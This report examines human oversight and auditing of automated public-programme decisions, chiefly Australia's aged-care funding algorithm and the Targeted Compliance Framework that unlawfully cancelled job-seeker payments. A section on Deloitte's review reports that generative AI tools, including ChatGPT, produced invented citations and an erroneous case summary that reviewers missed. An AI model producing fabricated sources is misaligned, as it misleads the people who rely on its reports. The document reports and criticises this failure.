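# Human oversight and auditing of AI systems that adjust public programme parameters in real time

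## What these systems change, and what oversight and audit mean

Many governments use software to work out what a public programme pays people, what it charges them and whom it serves first. Human oversight means that officials monitor this software, judge its results and step in when a result is wrong. An audit is a later and more systematic check on whether the results were lawful, accurate and fair. Both become harder when a result takes effect at once, since a person's money or place in a queue may change before any official has checked the result.

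### From an interview to a payment

In Australia, for example, an older person who wants help to keep living at home meets an assessor, who fills in a structured digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the trade publication Aged Care Insite, the questions cover physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Once the assessor finalises the answers, one algorithm assigns the person to one of eight funding levels and another sets a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives and how much of it. An official with delegated powers, the assessment delegate, then issues the approval. The delegate formally decides the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act but has little discretion. In internal emails and guidance released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026),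 officials wrote that these decisions must follow the methods in the rules. They also told assessors not to use the software's override function to move anyone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4.

A person's level determines their budget. From 1 July 2026, level 3 provided A$5,634.20 a quarter and level 4 provided A$7,617.13, according to the department's *Support at Home program* (2026). The difference is about A$7,900 a year, and annual budgets range from roughly A$11,000 at level 1 to A$80,000 at level 8. (Subsidy rates were due to rise again on 1 October to support higher wages for nurses, according to the department's *Funding for Support at Home*.) The payments agency Services Australia holds the budget, a tenth of it goes to care management, and the person agrees with a care provider how to spend the rest. Some people start on interim funding, which is 60% of the budget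 for their approved level (*Support at Home*, 2025), or about A$4,570 a quarter at level 4 on the July rates. People in the urgent category always get the full amount.

The funding level, the dollar value of each level, the priority category and the 60% share are all programme parameters, which are quantities or rules that decide what a public programme gives, charges or does first. Some apply to one person and others to everyone. If a new assessment moves a woman from level 3 to level 4, only her entitlement changes. When the government indexes the budgets each July, the value of level 4 rises for everyone on it, and a new weighting in the classification algorithm would change who reaches that level. An assessor looking at a single case may notice that the result looks odd, but only an official with access to all the results can find out whether the formula makes the same mistake for thousands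 of other people.

### Four speeds

"Real time" covers several speeds. The Australian tool produces its result at the moment of assessment, and the level then stays in place until somebody reassesses the person. A mistake can therefore last a long time, but an official could catch it in the pause before the approval letter.

Other programmes recalculate every pay period. Britain's Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, adjusts each monthly payment to the earnings that employers report to the tax authority, and South Africa checks bank accounts every month before it pays its relief grant. An error may disappear the next month or recur every month, and an appeal can easily take longer than the period in dispute.

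A suspension triggered by an event is less predictable because it can happen on any day. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support, and largely automated software can suspend their payments when a missed activity is recorded. A job seeker may learn of the suspension when the payment doesn't arrive.

Other systems re-allocate as they learn. Greece ran one at its borders in the summer of 2020, using incoming COVID-19 test results to choose which arriving travellers to test next. All four speeds therefore have documented uses, though the Greek system rationed tests rather than setting payments.

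### Fixed rules, learned models and adaptive systems

Systems that work at similar speeds can reach their results in different ways. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Universal Credit's monthly calculation works like this, as does the Australian tool. A learned model's weights (the numbers that set how much each input counts) are fitted to past data. Amsterdam tried to build such a model to screen welfare applications. An adaptive system, such as the Greek one, keeps changing its allocations after launch as new results arrive.

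Rule-based systems and learned models go wrong in different ways. A rule-based system fails when somebody writes a rule badly, when the law changes but the code does not, or when the input data are false. An auditor can compare the code with the law and work through test cases by hand. A learned model will be wrong about some people even when it works as designed, because it deals in likelihoods, so the auditor has to count errors over many cases where the true answer is known. For an adaptive system, the auditor also needs a daily log of the data the system held, since the same person might have got a different result a week earlier.

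Many people would not call rule-based systems AI, and neither does the Australian health department. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the department told a journalist it knew of no AI in aged care needs assessments. The assessment algorithm applies rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, and *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national auditor (ANAO), also describes it as rules-based. The distinction between rules and AI is a little blurred here because the designers drew on more than 22,000 trial assessments to build the classification, but the rules stay fixed until somebody amends them.

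Whether a system is labelled AI matters less for oversight than it might seem, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* makes a similar point. Automated decision-making is the broader term for software that produces all or part of an official decision, whether by fixed rules or a learned model. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similarly broad definition. The best reason to include fixed rules is that automating them also takes discretion away from front-line officials. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) builds on an older finding by the scholars Bovens and Zouridis that a front-line official could once soften a rule for a hard case, but after designers encode the rule, softening it means redesigning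 the system. The power to make exceptions passes to whoever writes the specification, whether the system uses a page of if-then statements or a neural network.

### Where a person can act

A person can step in at six points: when designing the rules, approving each result, watching the system and stopping it, overriding it, hearing appeals, and auditing afterwards. Each requires information, time, authority and competence, in different proportions. Drawing on Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS adds that the overseer's intentions must fit the role.

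Designers have the most time and the widest reach. They need to know the law and the people whom the programme serves, and they need permission to delay a launch. They also need information, such as the data from a three-month trial of the Australian tool, with 22,002 assessments, which the consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed. Fewer than 3% of participants had completed some of the tests, including a depression scale, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Taylor Fry also called it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding directly. Expertise achieves little at the design stage if the experts have no authority to act on it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise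 grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

A human in the loop is an official who must approve or change each result before it takes effect. These officials are often short of time, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which experimenters call automation bias. Incentives can make this worse. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, used fixed rules to compare tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and issued debt notices based on the differences. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices but processed many without properly checking them, because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Healthed says the notices went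 out with no human involvement in individual cases. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone reviewed the notices, which suggests that any review was minimal.

With a human on the loop, results take effect automatically while a person watches and can intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly; the watcher can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If she is right, totals, such as today's suspensions compared with last month's, would be more useful to watch than a stream of individual cases. It would also help to have a stop button that the watcher may press without asking a manager first.

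An override is an official's power to replace the system's result in a single case, and it requires both legal authority and the technical means. The Australian software has an override function, which assessors may use to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. For ongoing funding levels, however, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish employment offices could lawfully override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but EDPS reports that they faced heavy workloads, little training, unclear guidance and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides.

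Correcting an input is a different and weaker power. According to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, from 29 June 2026 Australian delegates could send an assessment back so that the assessor could amend the answers and obtain a revised result. This helps a person whose assessor recorded a wrong answer. But if every answer was right and the level is still too low, rerunning the same rules gives the same level.

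An appeal depends on the person affected noticing the error and having a reason plain enough to dispute. The reviewer also needs the power to substitute a new result, or the appeal only repeats the calculation. Dedyaev regards appeals as the only built-in way to push a system back from controlling people towards supporting them, because an agency that loses appeals has to bear some of the consequences of its own errors. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) treats review as essential, along with transparency and human oversight.

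Auditors work after the fact, so they have time, but they often lack records of the inputs, the version of the rules in force that day, the result and any human change to it. They need the authority to demand these records and enough knowledge of law and statistics to understand them. What they set out to examine also matters. The Ombudsman judged the administration of the Australian tool unreasonable but, as EconoTimes reports, did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often people received wrong results.

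### Errors, bias and misalignment

Suppose that a benefit agency runs a check on 1,000 recipients to find those who no longer qualify. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer qualifies | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Still qualifies | 60 (false positives) | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a person the check should have flagged but didn't. The check is right about 930 of 1,000 people, but 60 of the 100 people it flags still qualify. People who qualify outnumber the others by nineteen to one, so wrongly flagging about 6% of them (60 of 950) produces more flags than the 40 correct ones.

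If a flag stops the payment, those 60 people suffer an exclusion error, meaning the agency treats them as ineligible although they qualify. In a programme that looks for people to help, the false negatives are the ones who go without. Dedyaev compares two American systems, both of which he classes as predictive models, to show how much it matters who bears the consequences of a mistake. Los Angeles County uses one to prevent homelessness, and there the state bears them. Michigan's MiDAS, built to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely accused tens of thousands of recipients. It took nine years and a $20 million settlement to undo a system that one administrative decision had switched on. A yes-or-no table also hides the size of an error, which matters when there are eight funding levels and a single step can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

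A bias audit tests whether a system's errors or burdens fall unequally on different groups. If 200 of the 950 people who still qualify were born abroad, and 40 of the 60 false positives are among them, their false positive rate is 20%, against less than 3% for the other 750. To calculate these rates, the auditor must know each person's group, which agencies do not always record. False negatives are even harder to count, because agencies usually investigate only the people the software flags. Unless someone also investigated a random sample of the other 900, nobody would learn that ten of them no longer qualify.

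A misalignment audit tests whether the system does what the law and the programme's stated purpose require. Software can treat every group alike and still fail this test, most plainly by departing from the law. In 2022 the Australian parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a job seeker's payment under the Targeted Compliance Framework. *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* (iTnews) reported that nobody updated the software to match, and it kept stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years. The two agencies responsible accepted all seven recommendations in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). An error table would not have revealed this failure, because even a person who had missed an obligation was entitled to an official's judgement before losing the payment.

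Misalignment can also occur without breaking the law, when a system pursues a measured target that differs from the programme's purpose. A learned model trained on past investigations is prone to this because it predicts whom investigators caught, and they may have looked much harder at some people than at others. Managers can cause the same problem in a rule-based system by rewarding the wrong count, as Robodebt's managers did with debt notices. Dedyaev argues that budget politics pushes agencies this way because money saved and violations detected are easy to count within a budget year, unlike prevented crises. If an agency counted every stopped payment in the table as a saving, it would report 100 successes, even though 60 of those payments were to people who still qualified.

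## Job-seeker payments cancelled by software in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework runs on rule-based software that dates from July 2018. In April 2022 parliament changed the law behind one of the rules, but the software kept applying the old rule. Over the next 27 months it cancelled the payments of 964 people without an official making the decision the law required.

### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

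The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and is responsible for the software, while Services Australia pays the benefits. Most job seekers deal mainly with a contracted employment services provider, which sets their activities and records whether they complete them. These activities, known as mutual obligations, include agreeing to a job plan, applying for jobs and attending appointments. The table follows the steps in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

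| Event | Consequence | Who was supposed to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missed activity | Suspension, then a demerit | The provider: was there a valid reason, such as illness? |
| Third demerit | Interview about the person's circumstances | The provider: can this person meet the requirements? |
| Fifth demerit | Formal assessment and possible entry to the Penalty Zone | A Services Australia official: the same question |
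| First and second failures in the Penalty Zone | Loss of one week's payment, then two weeks' | A Services Australia official: was there a reasonable excuse? |
| Third failure in the Penalty Zone | Cancellation, four weeks without payment and a new application | A Services Australia official: was there a reasonable excuse and, from April 2022, is cancellation the right response? |

Demerits expire after six months, and someone who meets every requirement for three months leaves the Penalty Zone. A payment may be suspended before any of these decisions, and the provider may consider the person's reason afterwards. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), which DEWR commissioned, counted about 195,000 people with a suspended payment in the last quarter of 2024, or 30% of those with obligations.

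Section 42AM of the Social Security (Administration) Act provides a second route to cancellation, which begins with a suspension. DEWR's system notifies suspended people that they must reconnect with employment services, and they lose the payment altogether if they don't do so within four weeks. At August 2025 rates, four weeks without the main unemployment benefit cost at least A$1,430.

### From "must" to "may"

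Those 964 people lost their payments under a different provision, section 42AF(2), which covers repeated failures in the Penalty Zone. Before 8 April 2022, an official who found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. The wording then changed from "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether a penalty suited the particular person. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment with a provider but turns up later the same day.

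The procedure did not change. An official investigated the third failure and recorded whether there was a reasonable excuse. If there was none, the software cancelled the payment immediately. The Ombudsman found that officials did not consider the new question of whether to cancel. The process appeared to have a human in the loop because an official investigated each case, but the official decided only whether there was an excuse. Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever let officials exercise discretion, or that anyone had switched such a function off.

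The agencies nearly noticed the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 Services Australia asked DEWR for more detail about removing "must" and called it "critically important" that the two agencies meet. After the meeting DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that view. Inside DEWR, the policy team assumed the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording would do.

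### The delay, and the figure of 1,009

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue pointed out the fault in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. Its secretary paused cancellations under section 42AF(2) on 4 July 2024, without a public announcement, and the lawyers finalised their advice that September. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it was unclear whether DEWR should have acted in September 2023, but considered that it knew enough to stop by March 2024. The Ombudsman wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers by continuing. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman's office until 27 November 2024.

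On 24 September 2024 DEWR also paused cancellations under section 42AM. Around then it found that the software was counting the four weeks from the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice to reconnect, so people had two days less than the full four weeks. The pause then failed, and 45 more people lost their payments. DEWR told Deloitte that errors in its internal processes had caused the failure and that it had added daily manual checks.

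The reported total of 1,009 people includes 964 under section 42AF(2) and 45 under section 42AM. The first group lost their payments because nobody exercised a discretion, and the second because a stop order did not work. Some people in the first group had more than one cancellation, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting the 964.

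The total is an unreliable measure of how many people the system harmed. It leaves out 1,326 people affected by three other errors that DEWR disclosed, some of which kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. It also leaves out any unlawful cancellations under section 42AM before the September pause. The Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian article that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says that the section 42AM rules led to over 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. That figure counts all cancellations, lawful or not.

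### The Ombudsman's two investigations

For the first investigation, published in August 2025, the Ombudsman's office questioned both agencies and read their emails, drafting papers and descriptions of their quality checks. It concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law. It also found that DEWR had not produced a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers that the 2022 amending act required.

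The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR keep the cancellations paused until it had fixed the errors and could ensure that decisions complied with the law. It also recommended adding the missing safeguards, providing annual training on discretion, continuing to check the system against the law, and planning how to find and repair large-scale errors. Whenever the agencies drafted legislation, the Ombudsman wanted them to make clear who was responsible for checking the automated systems it affected. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

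The second investigation, published in December 2025, assessed whether the compensation and the decisions leading up to the cancellations were fair. The office observed Services Australia interviews, watched four recordings of investigations into missed obligations, and examined template letters and complaints information. In one recording, the official did not tell the job seeker about the right to a review. Four recordings are too few to show how often this happens, but the template cancellation letter had a similar weakness, because it put the information about reviews in small print at the end. The letter also gave no reason for the cancellation beyond the lack of a reasonable excuse.

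Officials also had little information about people's circumstances, because providers' notes were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet the requirements were based on information the person had only just disclosed. Someone who found it hard to talk to a stranger about homelessness or illness was therefore at a disadvantage, even with a human making the decision.

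First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments DEWR and Services Australia unlawfully cancelled, but on average 16% of people using provider-based services over most of the period. The software applied the same rule to everyone, so much of the gap probably arose earlier, when providers recorded demerits and officials assessed excuses. A bias audit could have revealed this disparity without showing that the cancellations were unlawful.

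The second report made eight recommendations, including better records from providers, written reasons for penalties, and ideally five days for people in the Penalty Zone to respond before a suspension. On 17 December 2025, DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for human decision-makers, who would consider risks such as homelessness and domestic violence before reducing or cancelling a payment. Given what the Ombudsman saw in the interviews, these officials will need better case notes as well as the authority to decide.

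DEWR chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average of about A$1,445 is close to four weeks of benefit, so most people probably got back little more than the missing payments. Anyone with further losses, such as penalties for missed bills, had to claim separately. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this approach unfair because it left people to find evidence from up to three years earlier for an error the agencies had made.

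### An audit that starts from the law

Both agencies had quality checks, but none found the fault. DEWR tested its software before each release against its business rules, the department's written description of what the system should do. The rules and the code both still reflected the old law, so they matched. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported its decisions, but its staff assumed the automated step was lawful.

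A better audit would start with the Act. The auditor would list each condition in a provision and find the part of the system that applies it, then trace each coded rule back to the provision that authorises it. For cancellations under section 42AF(2) between 2022 and 2024, the list would have looked roughly like this.

| Condition in the law | Where the system applied it |
|---|---|
| The person has persistently failed to meet obligations | Record of failures and current zone |
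| The person has no reasonable excuse | Finding entered by an official |
| An official decides whether to cancel | Nowhere |

Tracing the software's rules back to the law would also have exposed the same fault, because one rule cancelled payments directly after a finding of "no reasonable excuse", which no provision authorised any longer. Deloitte found that DEWR had no documented links between its business rules and the law. The business rules also mixed the programme's requirements with instructions that only kept the IT running.

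Next, the auditor runs invented cases, with the correct result written down beforehand. In one such case, a man in the Penalty Zone could miss a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse, his third failure there, but come in that afternoon. Under the old law, the correct result was to cancel his payment. After April 2022, the software should wait for an official's decision, so it would have failed the test by cancelling at once. Another case could test the dates. If a woman gets notice of a failure on 1 June and notice to reconnect on 3 June, her four weeks end on 1 July, but the faulty software would have cancelled her payment on 29 June.

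The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions advises agencies to test systems against the legislation from the start, after every modification and throughout their life. Here the law changed but the coded rule stayed the same, so a department that tested only after software changes would not have tested the system in response to the amendment. It would have done so only after an unrelated change, such as the repairs to other errors that DEWR released in August and September 2023. The department should retest the system after every amendment to the law, even when it believes the amendment changes nothing in practice.

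This kind of audit would not have helped the 45 people whose payments stopped after the September pause. To catch those cases, DEWR needed to check each day that cancellations under the paused provision had fallen to zero. Deloitte recommended several urgent measures, including a block to keep certain cancellations from passing from DEWR's system to Services Australia's. According to the Ombudsman's December report, DEWR was still holding cancellations back manually.

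Unlawful automation had already harmed people in Australia under the Robodebt scheme, which spread their annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, even if they had worked for only part of the year, and treated any difference from their declared income as evidence of a debt. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated this way, from a woman named Deanna Amato, was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023, two months before the lawyers' warning to DEWR, and made two recommendations about automated decisions. The first was a consistent legal framework, with plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, a clear route to review, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts could examine. The second was a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would have had no reason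 to share the agencies' assumption that nothing had changed. This second recommendation is also relevant to later plans for legislation.

DEWR had been drafting a safeguard, the Digital Protections Framework, since 2022. Its immediate response to the Royal Commission was to postpone this work so that the framework would be consistent with the government's wider response. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later.

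### Deloitte's review and its invented sources

Deloitte reviewed the system between December 2024 and June 2025. The Ombudsman's August report says Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable, while Deloitte's own statement calls it "functionally stable in executing programmed logic". Both descriptions fit, because the program reliably did what its code specified but the code had become dangerous to change. Years of hard-coded fixes had bypassed the intended rules engine and left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, with no full map of how the parts depended on one another. A repair to one error introduced another, which had wrongly penalised 73 people by the time DEWR found it in February 2024. Auditors therefore need to rerun their invented test cases after every repair, including those the software passed before.

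Deloitte concluded that it could give no assurance about the system's decisions, business rules or governance. The review was advisory and did not follow Australian auditing standards. Deloitte also gave no legal opinion, so DEWR needed a separate legal review to establish which decisions were unlawful.

In August 2025 a journalist told DEWR that the final report cited works that did not exist. One was a book about Centrelink, Services Australia's benefits arm, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had not written it. The June statement cites the same book. Deloitte (2025) confirmed in a letter to the Department of Finance that generative AI tools had caused citation errors. Its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to complete and format references and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. The case is real, but the summary also contained errors.

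Human checks also failed here. Deloitte's staff were trained in responsible AI use and reviewed the output, but missed some of the errors. On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, DEWR (2025) had listed broken links in the footnotes as formatting issues. Broken links can have innocent causes, but following one up might have revealed that the source was missing. The June statement also contains an error unrelated to citations. Its monthly averages for suspensions and demerits match the quarterly totals divided by four instead of three.

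Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at DEWR, complained that Deloitte had not told the department that AI caused the errors and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. DEWR later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, which puts the whole contract at A$439,000. The refund was a little over a fifth of that. A corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) appeared on 26 September, and Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department on 14 October.

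Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings. Its most important finding, that the software left no room for discretion, does not depend on the citations, and the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion from the agencies' evidence. The detailed findings about the code are harder for outsiders to judge. With DEWR's agreement, Deloitte had also used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the code, which only the corrected report discloses. In its letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte acknowledges that reviewers did not catch every error in the AI tools' output.

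### Cancellations resume

DEWR says two of the paused powers came back into use on 26 October 2026. One allows suspensions for refusing work. The other is section 42AM, under which the 45 people lost their payments during the earlier pause. In October DEWR also began inviting people to claim compensation, and it is considering responses to a public consultation on the draft Digital Protections Framework.

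The department's secretary, Duggan, had made the restart conditional on successful system testing, IT changes and better guidance for decision-makers (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Advocates told Brookes that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions (*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, 2026). The Antipoverty Centre says that the resumed rules allow cancellation without human oversight (*Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, 2026). Duggan's statement does not clearly contradict this, since it discusses human decision-makers in connection with the provisions that remain paused, including section 42AF(2), which DEWR expects to bring back in early 2027.

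## Home-care funding in Australia, where assessors cannot change the result

In aged care, the law itself removes officials' discretion, whereas in the job-seeker case the law gave them discretion and the software left it out. Since 1 November 2025, when the new Aged Care Act took effect, officials deciding on ongoing support at home have had to approve whatever level the Integrated Assessment Tool produces. A frail person can therefore be left with too little help even when the software follows the law exactly, and the assessor who met that person cannot change the level.

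### From answers to a funding level

The assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covered a Senate hearing in April 2026. Assessors conduct about 24% of assessments by phone, so in those cases they cannot watch the person get out of a chair or see the state of the kitchen.

The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Some measure memory and thinking, one measures mobility, and others cover incontinence and depression. An assessor uses only the tests that the person's circumstances call for. Assessors can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the level is known. Noting an unusual circumstance that fits none of the structured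 questions may therefore improve the advice a person gets without affecting their budget.

The classification algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their needs are already met. For example, two women may both struggle to shower and cook, but one has a daughter who helps every day. The third layer adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

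Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations, formulas that weight each factor, and an official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules do not specify these equations. Such weights normally come from fitting a formula to data, so this layer resembles a learned model with frozen weights, although the same answers still always produce the same level. An audit comparing the system with the law would have caught the job-seeker error, but an auditor cannot check these equations that way if the law does not contain them. The auditor would have to test them against evidence about what older people need.

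A separate algorithm sets the priority category, and for some people its errors may matter more than a wrong level. Motor neurone disease gradually paralyses the body, and a person who can still walk in March may need a hoist by winter. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of such cases. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with the disease, but this does not help people who are declining just as fast from other causes.

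### How the assessor lost the decision

Under section 65 of the Act, a delegate approves a person's access to services. The separate decision on the level, under section 78, must follow the Rules, which define the criteria for each level in section 81-10. According to the department's talking points for assessment organisations, which it released under freedom of information, these criteria are prescriptive and leave no room for an ongoing level other than the tool's.

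Senator Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that section 81-10 makes no reference to overriding assessments. He sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, and he said there had been no suggestion of guidelines that would prevent overrides. His reading is compatible with the department's conclusion, because if the Act tells officials to use a prescribed method, they need a provision that lets them depart from it, and there is none. The Ombudsman later read the law the same way. Scarr's complaint shows how easily parliament could miss the change, since members had to infer from a list of criteria that clinicians would lose their say.

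The designers had not always planned to stop assessors from changing the result. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people and could override its results. A national trial followed in 2023. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed its data, understood that the department would test the model substantially before using it. The results were supposed to inform how far a human would keep final responsibility for funding. Taylor Fry treated the possibility of a human making the final decision as an important condition of its opinion, and said it was outside its scope to judge whether the system could do without one.

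Officials told the April hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned of this much later. HelloCare (2025) reports that a guide from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results. The department scheduled the revised manual for release on 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect.

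Department staff expected objections and prepared answers, including one to the question of how anyone could know the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use their clinical judgement. The suggested answer promised regular monitoring and cited data from more than 22,000 assessments. Those data came from the trial whose reviewer had declined to say whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. The department also planned to monitor how often assessors used the override button and to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers, as part of managing the employers' contracts.

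At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that they checked whether assessors had filled in the tool properly. In her account, the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, made a similar argument in parliament in February. According to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026), he said that the algorithm relies on assessors documenting their advice first. The algorithm does rely on their structured answers, but not on the free text, where an assessor would explain why a case is unusual.

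A human delegate still checks the inputs and can catch a false answer. But a delegate who finds every answer correct must approve the level, even if it is plainly too low. Officials could not tell the hearing how many times delegates had challenged a result, so the department could not use those disagreements as a warning.

### Consistency and limited money

The government's main argument is that human discretion had produced unfair results. Greg Pugh, a senior official at the department, told the hearing that people with similar clinical needs often got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The best evidence the government has offered is the variation in approvals at level 4, the highest level under the old programme. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at that level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places have older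 or sicker populations, so a gap alone does not prove inconsistency, but one this large would be hard to explain by health alone.

Pugh also said that the old system had sometimes given people more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they cannot find a care worker or are saving for a crisis, as well as when their budget is too large. Breaking down the unspent money by level, region and availability of services would help to distinguish between these reasons.

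The department stresses that aged care funding is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. If officials can raise a person's level whenever they find the case sympathetic, families who argue well may gain at the expense of people with nobody to speak for them. A fixed formula removes that advantage when the level is decided, though a persuasive family may still influence the answers the assessor records.

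A consistent formula can still produce inconsistent treatment, because two assessors may score the same person differently and the algorithm then assigns different funding levels. The department could measure this by sending two assessors separately to the same people. The new system also preserves some of the old variation, because officials did not reassess people who moved across from the earlier programme. Two people with identical needs may therefore have different budgets only because one entered sooner.

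The algorithm saves time only after the interview, and most of the work comes before that, so it may do little to shorten waits. In October 2025, just before the change, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the ANAO. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) still listed lengthy waits for assessments among the programme's problems in July, along with flaws in the tool. The Inspector-General said these and other settings were all too often accelerating people's decline.

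### Measurement error and missing tests

An article in Aged Care Insite criticises the tool on statistical grounds, pointing out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the results. If each test gave the right score 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the chance that all 11 scores were right would be only 57%.

That illustrative figure exaggerates the problem in some ways. Few people take every test, a small error may not move anyone across the boundary between two levels, and an overestimate on one test can offset an underestimate on another. Errors in the same direction are more worrying. If proud people tend to say they are managing well, their scores will be too low on several tests, and averaging will not correct that. An assessor who noticed unopened bills and an empty fridge might have corrected it through an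 override.

The same article says there are no studies of how accurately integrated assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them. It also warns that the algorithm may give systematically less than experts would. The government could reply that the experts had been giving too much, which was one of its reasons for the reform. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare the formula with clinicians' decisions and also follow people at each level, recording falls, hospital admissions, moves into residential care and help people needed but did not get.

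The two sides also disagree about whether anyone had tested the tool. According to Liao, it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department cites the 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman noted the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Both sides are partly right, because assessors had tested the questions extensively, but not in their final combination with the formula and a ban on overrides. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also acknowledged they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

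The department says in its prepared answers that assessors may not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider culturally appropriate tests. One of these, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, is among the cognition tests that assessors rarely used in the first half of the 2023 trial. With so little early data, an auditor would want to check separately whether the tool underestimates the needs of First Nations people.

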